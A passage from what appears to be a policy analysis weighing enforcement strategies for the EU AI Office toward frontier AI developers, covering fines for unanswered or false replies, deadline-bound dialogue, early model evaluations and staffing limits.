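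The three strategies agree most about Birch. Even the Commission's position allows formal action once dialogue has failed, and a company that won't answer has ended the dialogue itself. The strategies disagree most about Alder, which is unfortunate because the AI Office will probably see cooperative companies with mediocre risk assessments more often than any other kind of case.

For fines, sorting seems the best of the three. It punishes indefensible conduct, gives the Commission first cases it is likely to win, and protects the supply of honest information. It also needs a large, published discount for prompt incident reports, without which quick fines could do more harm than good. As supporters of early action argue, the AI Office should also evaluate the most capable models early, including those of companies it gets on well with, because stolen weights can't be recovered through either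 fines or cooperation.

In most situations, the AI Office would first send the same basic questions to every frontier developer and check a sample of the answers. It would quickly fine developers that didn't answer or gave false answers. Where the standard is unsettled, it would discuss the issue with the developer under a written deadline, publish its conclusions, and fine later developers that fell short of them. If a harm could be irreversible, it would examine the model before considering penalties.

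This order would be wrong if evaluations made developers so guarded that they stopped volunteering information. The AI Office could check for this by comparing how many reports of incidents and near misses it receives before and after its first evaluations, though a drop could also mean that models had become safer.

The office also needs enough staff to do this. Fining developers for unanswered requests mostly takes lawyers, while evaluating models takes the 40 or so people in the safety unit, so the office could do both at once. If it can manage only a few evaluations a year, it should evaluate the models that could do the most damage, regardless of who made them or how well their developers answer requests.
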